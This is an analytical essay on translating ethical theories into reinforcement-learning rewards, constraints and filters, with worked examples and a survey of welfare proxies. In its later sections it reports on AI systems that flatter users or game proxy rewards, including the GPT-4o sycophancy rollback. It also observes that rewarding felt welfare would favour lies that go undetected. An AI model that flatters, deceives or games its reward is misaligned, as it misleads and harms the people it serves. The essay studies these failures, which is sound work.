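# Translating ethical theories into machine-computable objectives

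## What has to be translated, and into what

Machine ethics, a field on the border between computer science and moral philosophy, studies how to make machines act ethically. One of its ongoing problems is translating ethical theories into a form that a computer can evaluate. Philosophers write these theories in prose, for readers who already know what a promise is and can tell a harm from a disappointment. A computer needs a number to maximise, a constraint, a set of logical rules, or a model trained on examples that people have labelled. An encoding is a particular way of writing a theory in such a form. A theory has many possible encodings, and they can imply different actions.

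### Four families of theory

Ethical theories differ first in what they evaluate. Consequentialists evaluate outcomes, so whether an act is right depends only on its consequences, or on those of something related to it, such as a general rule. The best-known version is utilitarianism. In its classic form, an act is right if and only if it produces a greater total of good minus bad, summed over everyone, than any other act open to the agent, and the only good is pleasure. On this view, breaking a promise is wrong only because of its later effects on people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. One is that the total good matters rather than the average, and another is that a benefit to one person counts as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. A programmer who writes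 "maximise welfare" has to take a position on nearly all of these claims, knowingly or not.

Deontologists evaluate acts against duties, and most hold that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) adds that, on the familiar versions, an agent may not do a forbidden act even to prevent other people from doing more acts of the same kind. Each agent must obey the norm rather than maximise overall obedience to it, a requirement that causes programmers a good deal of trouble. Deontologists usually grant permissions as well, so a person may sometimes do less than the best.

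Virtue ethicists start from character. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) defines a good action in virtue ethics as one consistent with the dispositions a virtuous person would have. In its example, a woman on the subway helps an elderly man whom a group of teenagers is harassing. A consequentialist approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement, a deontologist because people have a duty to help others in distress, and a virtue ethicist because the woman showed benevolence and courage.

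Contractualists judge acts by principles that people could accept. Under T. M. Scanlon's 1998 formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles for regulating behaviour that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. A contractualist would presumably approve of the woman too, since victims of harassment could reasonably reject a principle that let every bystander look away. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, lists Scanlon's principles under deontology rather than as a separate family, treating them as one more source from which a designer might get rules. The distinction matters in practice because a deontological machine can start from a finished list of duties, while a contractualist one has to contain some account of who could object to what, unless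 its designer has worked that out beforehand.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

Much of the recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function that gives a number to each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. If the rewards along the way are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

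r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The aim of training is a policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over everything that might happen.

Bench-Capon uses a toy world taken from Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer an agent works or plays. Work costs pleasure and leaves a surplus of food for the winter; play gives pleasure and leaves no food. In winter a worker can feast or give the surplus away. A player has to ask for food, and dies if nobody gives any. Bench-Capon labels each move with the values it promotes or demotes, pleasure and life, and a reward function needs numbers in their place. Suppose that work scores −1, play +1, a feast +1 and death −10, that everything else scores 0, and that a player who asks will get food with probability p. The expected returns are then:

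- work, then feast: −1 + γ
- play, then ask: 1 − 10γ(1 − p)

Without discounting (γ = 1), play is the better policy only if p is above 0.9. If p is one half, play is better when γ is below one third, because the agent then gives little weight to the winter. Neither the −10 nor the discount factor comes from the fable, so someone has to choose them, and that choice determines whether the machine behaves like the ant or the grasshopper.

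These rewards also cover only the agent's own pleasure and survival. An agent trained on them will never give food away, since a feast scores 1 and a gift scores 0. The other story Bench-Capon plays out in this world is the Prodigal Son. A designer who wanted an agent to act like its generous father would have to include the other agent's survival in the reward.

The list of states is also part of the encoding, though designers tend to treat it as a neutral description of the world. In a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. In Aesop's fable, the ant refuses to share because the grasshopper idled all summer. If the winter state records only who is hungry, no reward function defined on it can treat an idler differently from someone whose food store burned down. A classic utilitarian can accept this to some extent, because on that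 view the past matters only through its effects on what comes next. But a deontologist who cares about promises will insist that the state record who promised what to whom.

### What counts as a faithful encoding

The least demanding standard is that the encoding require, permit and forbid the same things as the theory. Bench-Capon asks for roughly this. The agents in that paper only have to behave as we would expect an ethical human being to behave, and their motives are not considered. A deontological agent of this kind follows rules that its designer chose, but not for the sake of the moral law, a motive that was central to Kant's ethics. Bench-Capon argues that people need ethical machines now, that this weak kind is feasible, and that the strong kind may be a long way off.

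That seems a reasonable engineering position, but matching verdicts achieves less than it might seem. Several philosophers have argued, though others dispute it, that any plausible moral theory could be represented as a version of consequentialism if outcomes are described richly enough. "I broke my promise" would then itself be a bad feature of the outcome for the agent who broke it. If the claim is right, some scoring of outcomes reproduces the deontologist's verdicts exactly, and we could never tell from the verdicts alone which theory a machine embodies.

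A stricter standard requires the encoding to rank all the options as the theory does. This matters when the best option is unavailable and the machine has to take the next one. An encoding can fail this standard by adding comparisons the theory doesn't make, as well as by leaving out ones it does. Many deontologists hold that two acts can both be permissible although one does more good, and may offer no further guidance on which to choose. A reward function, however, must score one act higher or score them exactly equal, and any trivial bonus will break a tie. The sizes of the gaps between scores aren't part of a ranking, but they start to matter once someone adds up the scores of several theories.

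The most demanding standard requires a machine to act for the same reasons the theory gives. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a rule-utilitarian machine and a Kantian one might run on identical rules. For the rule-utilitarian, the rules bind because following them maximises well-being in the long run, while for the Kantian they bind because a good will requires it. They also give the case of John, who intends to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed and so tells her the truth. A Kantian condemns the act even though nothing bad came of it, but a machine that checks only whether statements are true will approve it.

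Reasons are perhaps hardest to leave out of contractualism, because Scanlon's theory is also about which forms of reasoning people can justify to one another. Yet critics have called the theory redundant, and Suikkanen's *Contractualism* lists this among the main objections to it. They usually argue that whatever makes a principle reasonable to reject, such as the suffering it would cause, already makes the act wrong without any appeal to agreement. A programmer who accepted this argument could score the suffering directly, and the machine might then give contractualist verdicts without representing anyone's objection.

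*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) starts from the premise that teaching ethics through rewards tends to favour consequentialism, because designers attach the numbers to the outcomes of actions. It proposes extending reinforcement learning with explicit reasoning about norms. Researchers can test whether a machine's output depends on the features that the theory counts as relevant without first settling whether the machine can act *for* a reason in the full human sense. For example, they can remove a promise from a case, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the choice changes. This matters in practice because a machine that reaches the right verdicts by relying on other features may fail on cases nobody has tested.

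### From logic to learned models

For its first decade or so, machine ethics mostly involved writing rules. Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed 49 papers describing 48 machines and found that logical reasoning was by far the most common technique. Only about a tenth of the papers relied on learning alone. They classed 15 of the papers as deontological and nine as consequentialist, and found no machine built purely on virtue ethics. They suspect that classical techniques dominated because rules in a program correspond directly to rules in a deontological theory.

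Reinforcement learning came to machine ethics later. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a systematic review of papers published before January 2024, reports that such work rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023. By far the most common method was to change the reward function, which 22 papers did, while 8 changed the policy. The review classes 12 papers as deontological, 11 as consequentialist and 4 as virtue ethics. Another 13 take their values from human judges or demonstrators rather than from a theory, and 5 specify neither. A few papers appear in two groups. The review has no contractualist group, although some papers deal with sharing resources fairly.

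I would not lean hard on the near tie between duties and consequences, <br>

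## Choosing between a reward, a constraint, a rule and a trained classifier

A designer who has settled on a theory still has to choose a mathematical form for it, and no form suits every theory. The table lists five forms. J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, and J₁ and J₂ are its expected returns under two reward functions, such as one for safety and one for speed.

| Form | How the machine chooses | What the theory must provide |
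|---|---|---|
| Single reward | maximise J(π) | a complete ranking, with a finite rate of exchange between any two goods |
| Reward under a constraint | maximise J₂(π), subject to J₁(π) ≥ c | a threshold c for one good, and no credit for exceeding it |
| Lexical priority | maximise J₁(π), and use J₂(π) only to break ties | an order of importance, with no rate of exchange |
| Filter | maximise J(π), using only the actions permitted in each state | a yes-or-no verdict on every action |
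| Learned scorer | fit a function to labelled cases, then use it as a reward or a filter | judgments regular enough to learn from |

Suppose a delivery robot has three routes. One goes through a crowd, takes 4 minutes and has a 2% chance of injuring someone. Another skirts the crowd in 6 minutes with a 0.5% chance, and a detour takes 15 minutes with no risk. With a single reward, the designer has to decide how many minutes of travel time an injury is equivalent to. If the answer is 100, the robot goes through the crowd. At 1,000 it skirts the crowd, and at 10,000 it takes the detour.

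If the designer instead caps the risk at 1%, the best single route skirts the crowd. But the robot can do better by choosing its route at random. If it goes through the crowd one time in three and skirts it otherwise, its overall risk is exactly 1% and its average time falls to 5 minutes 20 seconds. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, note that the best policy under a constraint may have to randomise like this and may depend on where the agent starts. With lexical priority, if the problem is finite and future outcomes are discounted, some fixed policy without randomness is best from every starting point.

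Lexical priority for safety sends the robot on the detour, even if the detour takes a week and the other routes carry a risk of only one in a billion. When every route carries a slightly different risk, exact ties almost never happen, so speed almost never affects the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives which cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

With a filter that forbids any risk of injury, the robot also takes the detour. But if the detour is closed, lexical priority selects the less dangerous of the two remaining routes, while the filter permits no action unless standing still is safe.

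Filters also handle prohibitions better than positive duties. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a robot carries parcels over a narrow bridge from which people sometimes fall. A filter can stop the robot from pushing anyone into the river, but blocking actions won't produce the series of steps needed to rescue someone already in the water. The robot therefore uses a separately trained network for rescues. Rules such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" determine which duties apply, and an ordering of the rules settles conflicts. The robot learns the rules and their ordering from a moral judge who corrects it case by case. One machine can therefore combine several of the forms.

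A learned scorer, such as a classifier trained on the labelled scenarios in the ETHICS dataset, only postpones the choice, because its output must eventually be used as a reward or a filter. Most methods that learn a reward from people's judgments fit a single number to each step. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that such a model is wrong from the outset if the judgments don't have that structure, and more data will not fix it.

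### When a goal reduces to a single reward

Reinforcement learning researchers have long worked with the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for this to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. They then ask when a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, can represent the preference. It can if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

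- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, and has no other effect on their comparison.

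The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and they guarantee a utility u for whole histories. The fifth lets the designer split that utility into steps, so that u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Several ethical views violate one of these axioms. Completeness allows indifference between two options but requires that they be comparable, and some philosophers think that virtues such as justice and mercy are incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. A pluralist about value who writes a reward function therefore gives up part of the theory, whatever numbers they choose.

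Lexical priority violates continuity. Suppose that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe option. Take two safe options, A better than B, and mix some chance of the terrible outcome into A. Continuity requires that some chance make the mixture exactly as good as B, but the mixture is worse than B at any positive chance and better at zero. Mathematicians have known since Hausner's work in the 1950s that representing such preferences takes a list of numbers, compared in order. Shakerinava and colleagues show that with a single terrible outcome two numbers are enough: the probability of avoiding it, and the expected utility if the agent avoids it.

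Constraints on expected values violate independence as well as continuity. Suppose policy A earns a company 1 and leaves its customers' trust unchanged, B earns 3 through a lie that reduces trust by 1 unit, and C earns nothing and increases trust by 1 unit. If the expected change in trust must not be negative, A is preferred to B. Now suppose a fair coin decides between each of them and C. The mixture with A earns 0.5 on average. The mixture with B earns 1.5 and its expected change in trust is zero, so it satisfies the constraint and is preferred. Anyone who thinks that lying is wrong should be uneasy about this. A constraint on an average is much weaker than a prohibition, because it allows the agent to risk a lie if it is equally likely to do something that adds as much trust as the lie would remove.

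Skalse and Abate prove that when several rewards are combined to rank policies, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the combination is a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes lexical priority, constraints, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and judging a policy by its worst score on any of the rewards, which a designer might do to make a machine look after whoever is worst off.

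They extend the analysis to two other kinds of goal. One is caution about risk, such as preferring a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the total grows, but when the discount factor is at least one half, no Markov reward gives a return equal to such a utility across all possible histories. The other kind concerns what the agent *could* do, as in "always be able to return to where you started". A suitable reward exists for any one environment, but writing it requires working out every state from which return is possible, and no single reward works in all environments. Moral instructions often have this form. For example, a doctor should leave a patient able to change their mind, whether or not the patient ever does.

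These results concern matching the whole ranking of policies, which is far harder than matching only the best policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that a designer can make any one fixed policy optimal by giving a reward of +1 for each action that follows it and −1 for each that departs from it. However, the designer must already know the right action in every state to write that reward, so it doesn't help determine what is right. It also treats all departures in a given state as equally bad. Skalse and Abate require the reward to match the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy.

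### Treating like patients alike

When a theory accepts more than one policy, a Markov reward may not be able to capture even which policies it accepts. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of histories. They prove that under each definition, some tasks have no Markov reward. One example is an agent on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. The moral principle that like cases should be treated alike is a similar requirement.

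Suppose two patients, alike in every relevant respect, come to a clinic one after the other. The machine can give each a drug or wait. Either choice is acceptable, provided both patients get the same. The state records only which patient is present. Let the rewards be a for treating the first patient and b for waiting, and c and d for the same choices with the second. The returns are:

- treat both: a + γc
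- wait with both: b + γd
- treat only the first: a + γd
- treat only the second: b + γc

The first two returns add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the last two. If treating both and waiting with both are each optimal, with return M, the returns of the two unequal policies must also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so each equals M, and unequal treatment is optimal too. Letting the two acceptable policies have different returns doesn't help, because they can't each score higher than both unequal policies when the two totals are equal.

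In their appendix, Abel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a two-state task with the same structure, and show that changing the discount factor or how states follow one another makes no difference. A designer could reward only the drug. The machine would then treat both patients alike, but it would no longer be free to wait, which the theory permits.

To measure how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a reward if one exists and reports if none does. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment, though, and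 a task may have a reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

Adding memory solves the two-patient problem. If the state also records what the first patient received, the designer can give a reward of 1 when the second receives the same and 0 otherwise. Both policies that treat the patients equally then return γ, and both that treat them unequally return 0. Bowling and colleagues trace the original failure to the fifth axiom, because the value of treating the second patient depends on what came before. With complete memory, that axiom is unnecessary because the reward for each step can be the amount by which it raises the utility of the whole history. The same approach also allows for caution about risk.

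Memory, however, greatly increases the number of states the machine must track. With ten kinds of patient and two possible treatments, it must record for each kind whether anyone has come yet and, if so, which treatment that person got. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Someone also has to decide which patients count as alike, and that decision involves most of the moral judgment. Memory also doesn't help with incomparable values, lexical priority or caps on expected harm, because none of those problems comes from forgetting the past.

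The designer can also use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards can pick it out. For the two patients, ignoring discounting, the designer could score +1 for treating the first and −1 for treating the second, and require an expected total of exactly zero. Of the four deterministic policies, only the two that treat the patients equally pass. But a machine that tosses a separate coin for each patient also passes, even though it treats them differently half the time.

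### Which moral concepts fit which parts of the machine

Even if a reward produces the right behaviour, it is still unclear what its numbers mean in moral terms. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, approach this through metanormative theory, the study of concepts such as "right" and "reason" in morality, prudence and other domains. They distinguish four main classes of concept. Deontic concepts, such as right and forbidden, don't come in degrees, while evaluative concepts, such as good and better, do. Fittingness concerns whether a response gets things right. For example, it is fitting to donate to a medical charity because people are dying, but not because its doctors have brown eyes. The fourth class is reasons, which count for or against an action.

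In their analysis, actions and policies can be right, good or fitting. A reward comes in degrees, so it can only measure goodness or the weight of a reason. An action is right if it belongs to the policy that maximises the moral reward, so an action that is bad on its own can still be right. Similarly, the ant's summer work has a reward of −1 but belongs to the most prudent policy when the discount factor is high enough.

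Knoks and Slavkovik see two difficulties in treating a reward as a reason. An action usually has several reasons for and against it, but a reward is a single number. Reasons also differ in kind, so it is doubtful that they can always be added up. In their example, a person breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to save a drowning child. The rescue outweighs the promise, but the promise still explains why the person feels a need to apologise. If the rescue scores 10 and the broken promise −1, the machine receives only the total, 9, which is not enough to determine that it owes an apology.

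Giving each value its own reward partly addresses this, and Knoks and Slavkovik credit a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues with that advantage. The system ranks the values in strict lexical order. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the order never changes, whereas most philosophers think that the importance of a promise relative to someone's welfare varies with the situation. A designer could split the values more finely, ranking danger to life above promises and minor discomfort below them. That would handle the drowning child, but the designer would have to weigh the values in advance for every kind of case.

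Their other objection concerns "achievement", a value that stands for the agent's own task. The system counts it as an ethical value that can rank anywhere but first. If it ranks second of three, the agent will sacrifice any amount of the third value for the slightest gain in its own task. Knoks and Slavkovik would class achievement as self-interest. If it were ranked last, it would only decide between policies that are equally good morally.

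## Measuring welfare for a utilitarian reward

Utilitarianism is already stated as a maximization problem, which makes it look like the easiest ethical theory to write as a reward, but nobody can measure welfare directly. A designer has to decide what welfare consists of, whose welfare counts, over what period, and which observable quantity will stand in for it. Utilitarians disagree about the first three questions, and their theory doesn't specify which observable quantity to use.

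### What welfare consists of

Philosophers usually classify theories of welfare using a taxonomy that Derek Parfit published in 1984, which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes and criticises. Hedonists think that the best thing for someone is whatever makes their life happiest. Desire theorists think it is whatever best fulfils their desires over their whole life. Objective list theorists think that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

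The choice can change what a machine does. In the clinic case, a machine manages a scarce drug. It has promised the drug to Ana, but two other patients also need it. The machine can keep the promise (KEEP), divide the drug among the three (SPLIT), or deceive Ana, who will never find out, and give the drug to the other two (LIE). The table gives total welfare for the three patients.

| Option | Only felt welfare counts | Undetected deception also counts |
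|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 15 | 15 |
| SPLIT | 16 | 16 |
| LIE | 20 | 14 |

The machine lies if it uses the hedonist's figures. Ana's own score under LIE is 3, and the deception doesn't lower it because she never feels deceived. But suppose she has a strong preference not to be deceived. A desire theorist can say that the lie frustrates this preference whether or not she knows about it, and that her score is really −3. LIE then falls from first place to last, and the machine chooses SPLIT.

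The ranking depends on the size of the deduction as well as on the theory. LIE still scores higher than SPLIT if the deduction is less than 4, and no desire theory implies that it must be 6. An objective list theorist could make the same deduction even if Ana didn't mind being deceived, on the ground that knowing the truth about one's own treatment is good for a person. Another drawback of rewarding felt welfare is that it penalises only the lies people discover, so training on it would tend to produce a machine whose lies go undetected.

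Jeremy Bentham measured pleasure by its intensity and duration, which suits a reward summed over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates a problem with this measure through a choice between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life, as long as you like, of a barely sentient oyster. If the human enjoys 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster 0.01, the oyster's total overtakes the human's after 800,000 years. J. S. Mill held that some pleasures are worth more than any amount of others. A designer who agrees needs lexical priority, which no single reward can express. Designers who train a model on people's judgments of which situation is more pleasant, as with some of the labels in ETHICS, have in effect chosen hedonism, and probably Bentham's version.

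Desire theorists have to say which desires count. People often want things because they are misinformed, so many of them count only what a person would want if they knew the facts. Records of clicks and purchases don't contain those desires.

An objective-list measure of welfare requires someone to choose what goes on the list. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) score language models on seven dimensions, using 1,229 questions. Six come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. Hilliard and colleagues added the seventh, faith and spirituality, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. VanderWeele had regarded religious community as a route to flourishing, not one of its principal components. The overall score is a geometric mean, so one low dimension pulls down the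 whole. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100 overall and 43 on faith. Without faith it would have scored 78. It is hard to see what experiment could show which figure better measures flourishing.

### Whose welfare, and on what scale

Most philosophers apply a single account of welfare to every individual whose life can go well or badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that includes non-human animals and perhaps AI systems. But developers mostly train chatbots to satisfy the person using them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this training largely leaves out effects on everyone else. The clinic totals are limited in the same way because they cover only three patients. LIE leads SPLIT by 4 on the hedonist's figures, so the ranking would reverse if the lie reduced the combined welfare of staff and future patients by more than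 4.

Any formula for adding up welfare also requires a common unit. The utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms guarantee don't supply one, because they represent one person's preferences and would represent them equally well if all were multiplied by ten. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that every mind is inscrutable to others, and most economists came to agree. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* recounts this history, then defends comparison on commonsense grounds. In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) argues that if information about welfare can come only from preferences, comparison between people is impossible, and treats that as a reason to reject the premise. A designer who infers welfare entirely from choices and then adds it up across users accepts the premise but makes the comparisons it rules out.

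Some philosophers also doubt that these utilities measure welfare at all. John Harsanyi used them to argue for utilitarianism, but Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had not shown any connection between the utilities and well-being. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that talk of amounts of well-being has no precise quantitative meaning independent of such utilities. Even if Greaves is right, a designer still has to decide how much a unit of one person's utility counts against a unit of another's.

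In the clinic case, the exchange rate decides the outcome. Suppose everyone agrees that the deception frustrates Ana's preferences, but they disagree about how her loss compares with the other patients' relief. If one unit of her loss counts as much as w units of their relief, LIE totals 20 − 6w, and SPLIT wins only if w is above two thirds. A common workaround is to rescale everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1. That is also a moral decision, and an unattractive one in a clinic, because curing one patient's headache could then count as much as saving another's life.

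Designers can often ignore the zero point of a welfare scale. If the same people exist whatever the machine does, adding 10 to one person's score under every option raises every total by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged. The zero point matters once an action affects who exists or for how long. Suppose a care robot's yearly reward is a patient's life satisfaction, which the patient rates at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the designer treats 0 as neutral, each extra year of life adds 4 to the robot's return. Treating the midpoint as neutral means each extra year subtracts 1, so the return is higher if the patient dies sooner. Philosophers define the zero point as the level below which a life is worse for the person than no life at all. Satisfaction surveys don't generally include a question about where on the scale that level lies.

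### Over what period

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, denied that the date of a pleasure affects its value. Reinforcement learning researchers nevertheless set the discount factor below 1 for technical reasons such as keeping endless sums finite. In a utilitarian reward, this amounts to a moral judgment that later welfare matters less. Suppose physiotherapy lowers a patient's welfare by 1 unit a day for 30 days and then raises it by half a unit a day for a year. Without discounting, the net benefit is 152.5 units. With a daily discount factor of 0.99 it falls to about 10, and with 0.98 it is about −9, so a machine using 0.98 would advise against the treatment. A utilitarian can discount for the chance that a benefit never arrives, but that would justify 0.98 only for a patient with a 2% chance of dying each day.

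Some philosophers think that a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if both contain the same total well-being. Discounting favors the life that gets worse, because it gives more weight to good years that come early. Others argue that well-being can only be assessed over a whole life, in which case a reward for a single day has no clear meaning.

How long the designer waits before measuring also matters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with its user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging,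 out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. A designer who stopped measuring then would have picked a relationship-seeking version, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions brought no discernible benefit to emotional or social health, and they made people sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

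Desire theorists face a particular problem if a machine can create the desires it then satisfies, because a reward for satisfied desires will favour creating ones that are easy to satisfy. The designer has to decide whether to count the desires people had before they met the machine or those they have afterwards. I know of no neutral way to choose, and measuring for longer doesn't provide one.

### What stands in for welfare

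No instrument measures welfare directly, so designers train on something they can record. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), which proposes human flourishing as the criterion of success for AI, concedes that most companies can't wait for a lengthy study and will need indicators they can track in real time. Anderson and colleagues describe a similar pressure within training, where feedback becomes sparser and noisier the longer an outcome takes to appear, so models learn from whatever signal is plentiful.

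On social media, that signal is engagement, meaning clicks, replies, reposts and time spent. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

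Overall, Twitter users preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological feed, but by only 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Yet the algorithm was a success when judged by engagement alone, since Twitter's own experiments had found that it increased the time people spent on the platform.

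Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's pool of about twenty tweets by that person's stated preferences. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The pool was small and the algorithm had chosen half of it, so a platform choosing from millions of tweets might do better. Stated preferences are also only a proxy for welfare, and a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist could each object to them.

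Chatbot developers rely more on approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

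The tests before release relied on similar signals. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the model. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

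Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, randomly assigned 1,604 people to sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies about a personal conflict. Half read replies to an invented dilemma, and the rest discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both studies, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality. But those who received them were less willing to repair the conflict, for instance by apologising. Their willingness was 28% lower for the invented dilemma and 10% lower for the real conflict. A reward based only on users' ratings would miss the effect on the other person in the conflict, who presumably would have welcomed an apology.

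How often people take a chatbot's advice is also a poor measure of welfare. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Anderson and colleagues add that following the advice did not improve the participants' well-being.

Other researchers have begun to score models on welfare more directly. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) turned expert criteria into 809 measures of a model's behaviour and applied them to ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated users. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. In learning and skill development they avoided harm in only 16.3%, and the failures often involved doing a student's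 work for them. The simulated users were deliberately trying to make the models fail, so these rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The benchmark measures behaviour that experts expect to affect people, not the effects themselves, so it is still a proxy for welfare, though probably a closer one than a user's thumbs-up.

A short test can miss effects on well-being that take time to appear. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on four facets of well-being: cognitive, social, emotional, and one covering identity and agency. One study it cites followed cancer specialists using AI for a year and found early gains in productivity alongside a gradual loss of expertise that a satisfaction rating in the first week would have missed.

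### Why optimising a proxy widens its error

A proxy can be accurate on average and still mislead a machine that maximises it. Suppose that a reply's rating equals its true benefit plus an independent error, and that benefit and error are each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among ten random replies, the one with the highest rating has an average benefit of about 1.1 and an average error of about 1.1. Among a thousand, both averages are about 2.3. Choosing the highest rating selects for error as much as for benefit, so the rating overstates the benefit by more as the number of replies grows. Optimisation still helps in this example, but only half as much as the ratings suggest.

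Choosing the highest-rated reply can also do outright harm if rating errors are rare but large. Suppose that ratings are correct for 999 replies in a thousand, with benefits spread evenly from 0 to 5. The remaining reply is manipulative, and people rate it 10 although its true value is −5. If the machine generates ten replies and picks the highest-rated, it picks a manipulative one about 1% of the time, and the average benefit is about 4.5. With a thousand replies, it picks a manipulative one 63% of the time, and the average is −1.3. With ten thousand, it does so almost every time. The ratings are as accurate as before, but a wider search is more likely to reach the cases where they are wrong. Training has a similar effect, since it makes highly rated kinds of reply more common.

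### Using more measures, or optimising less

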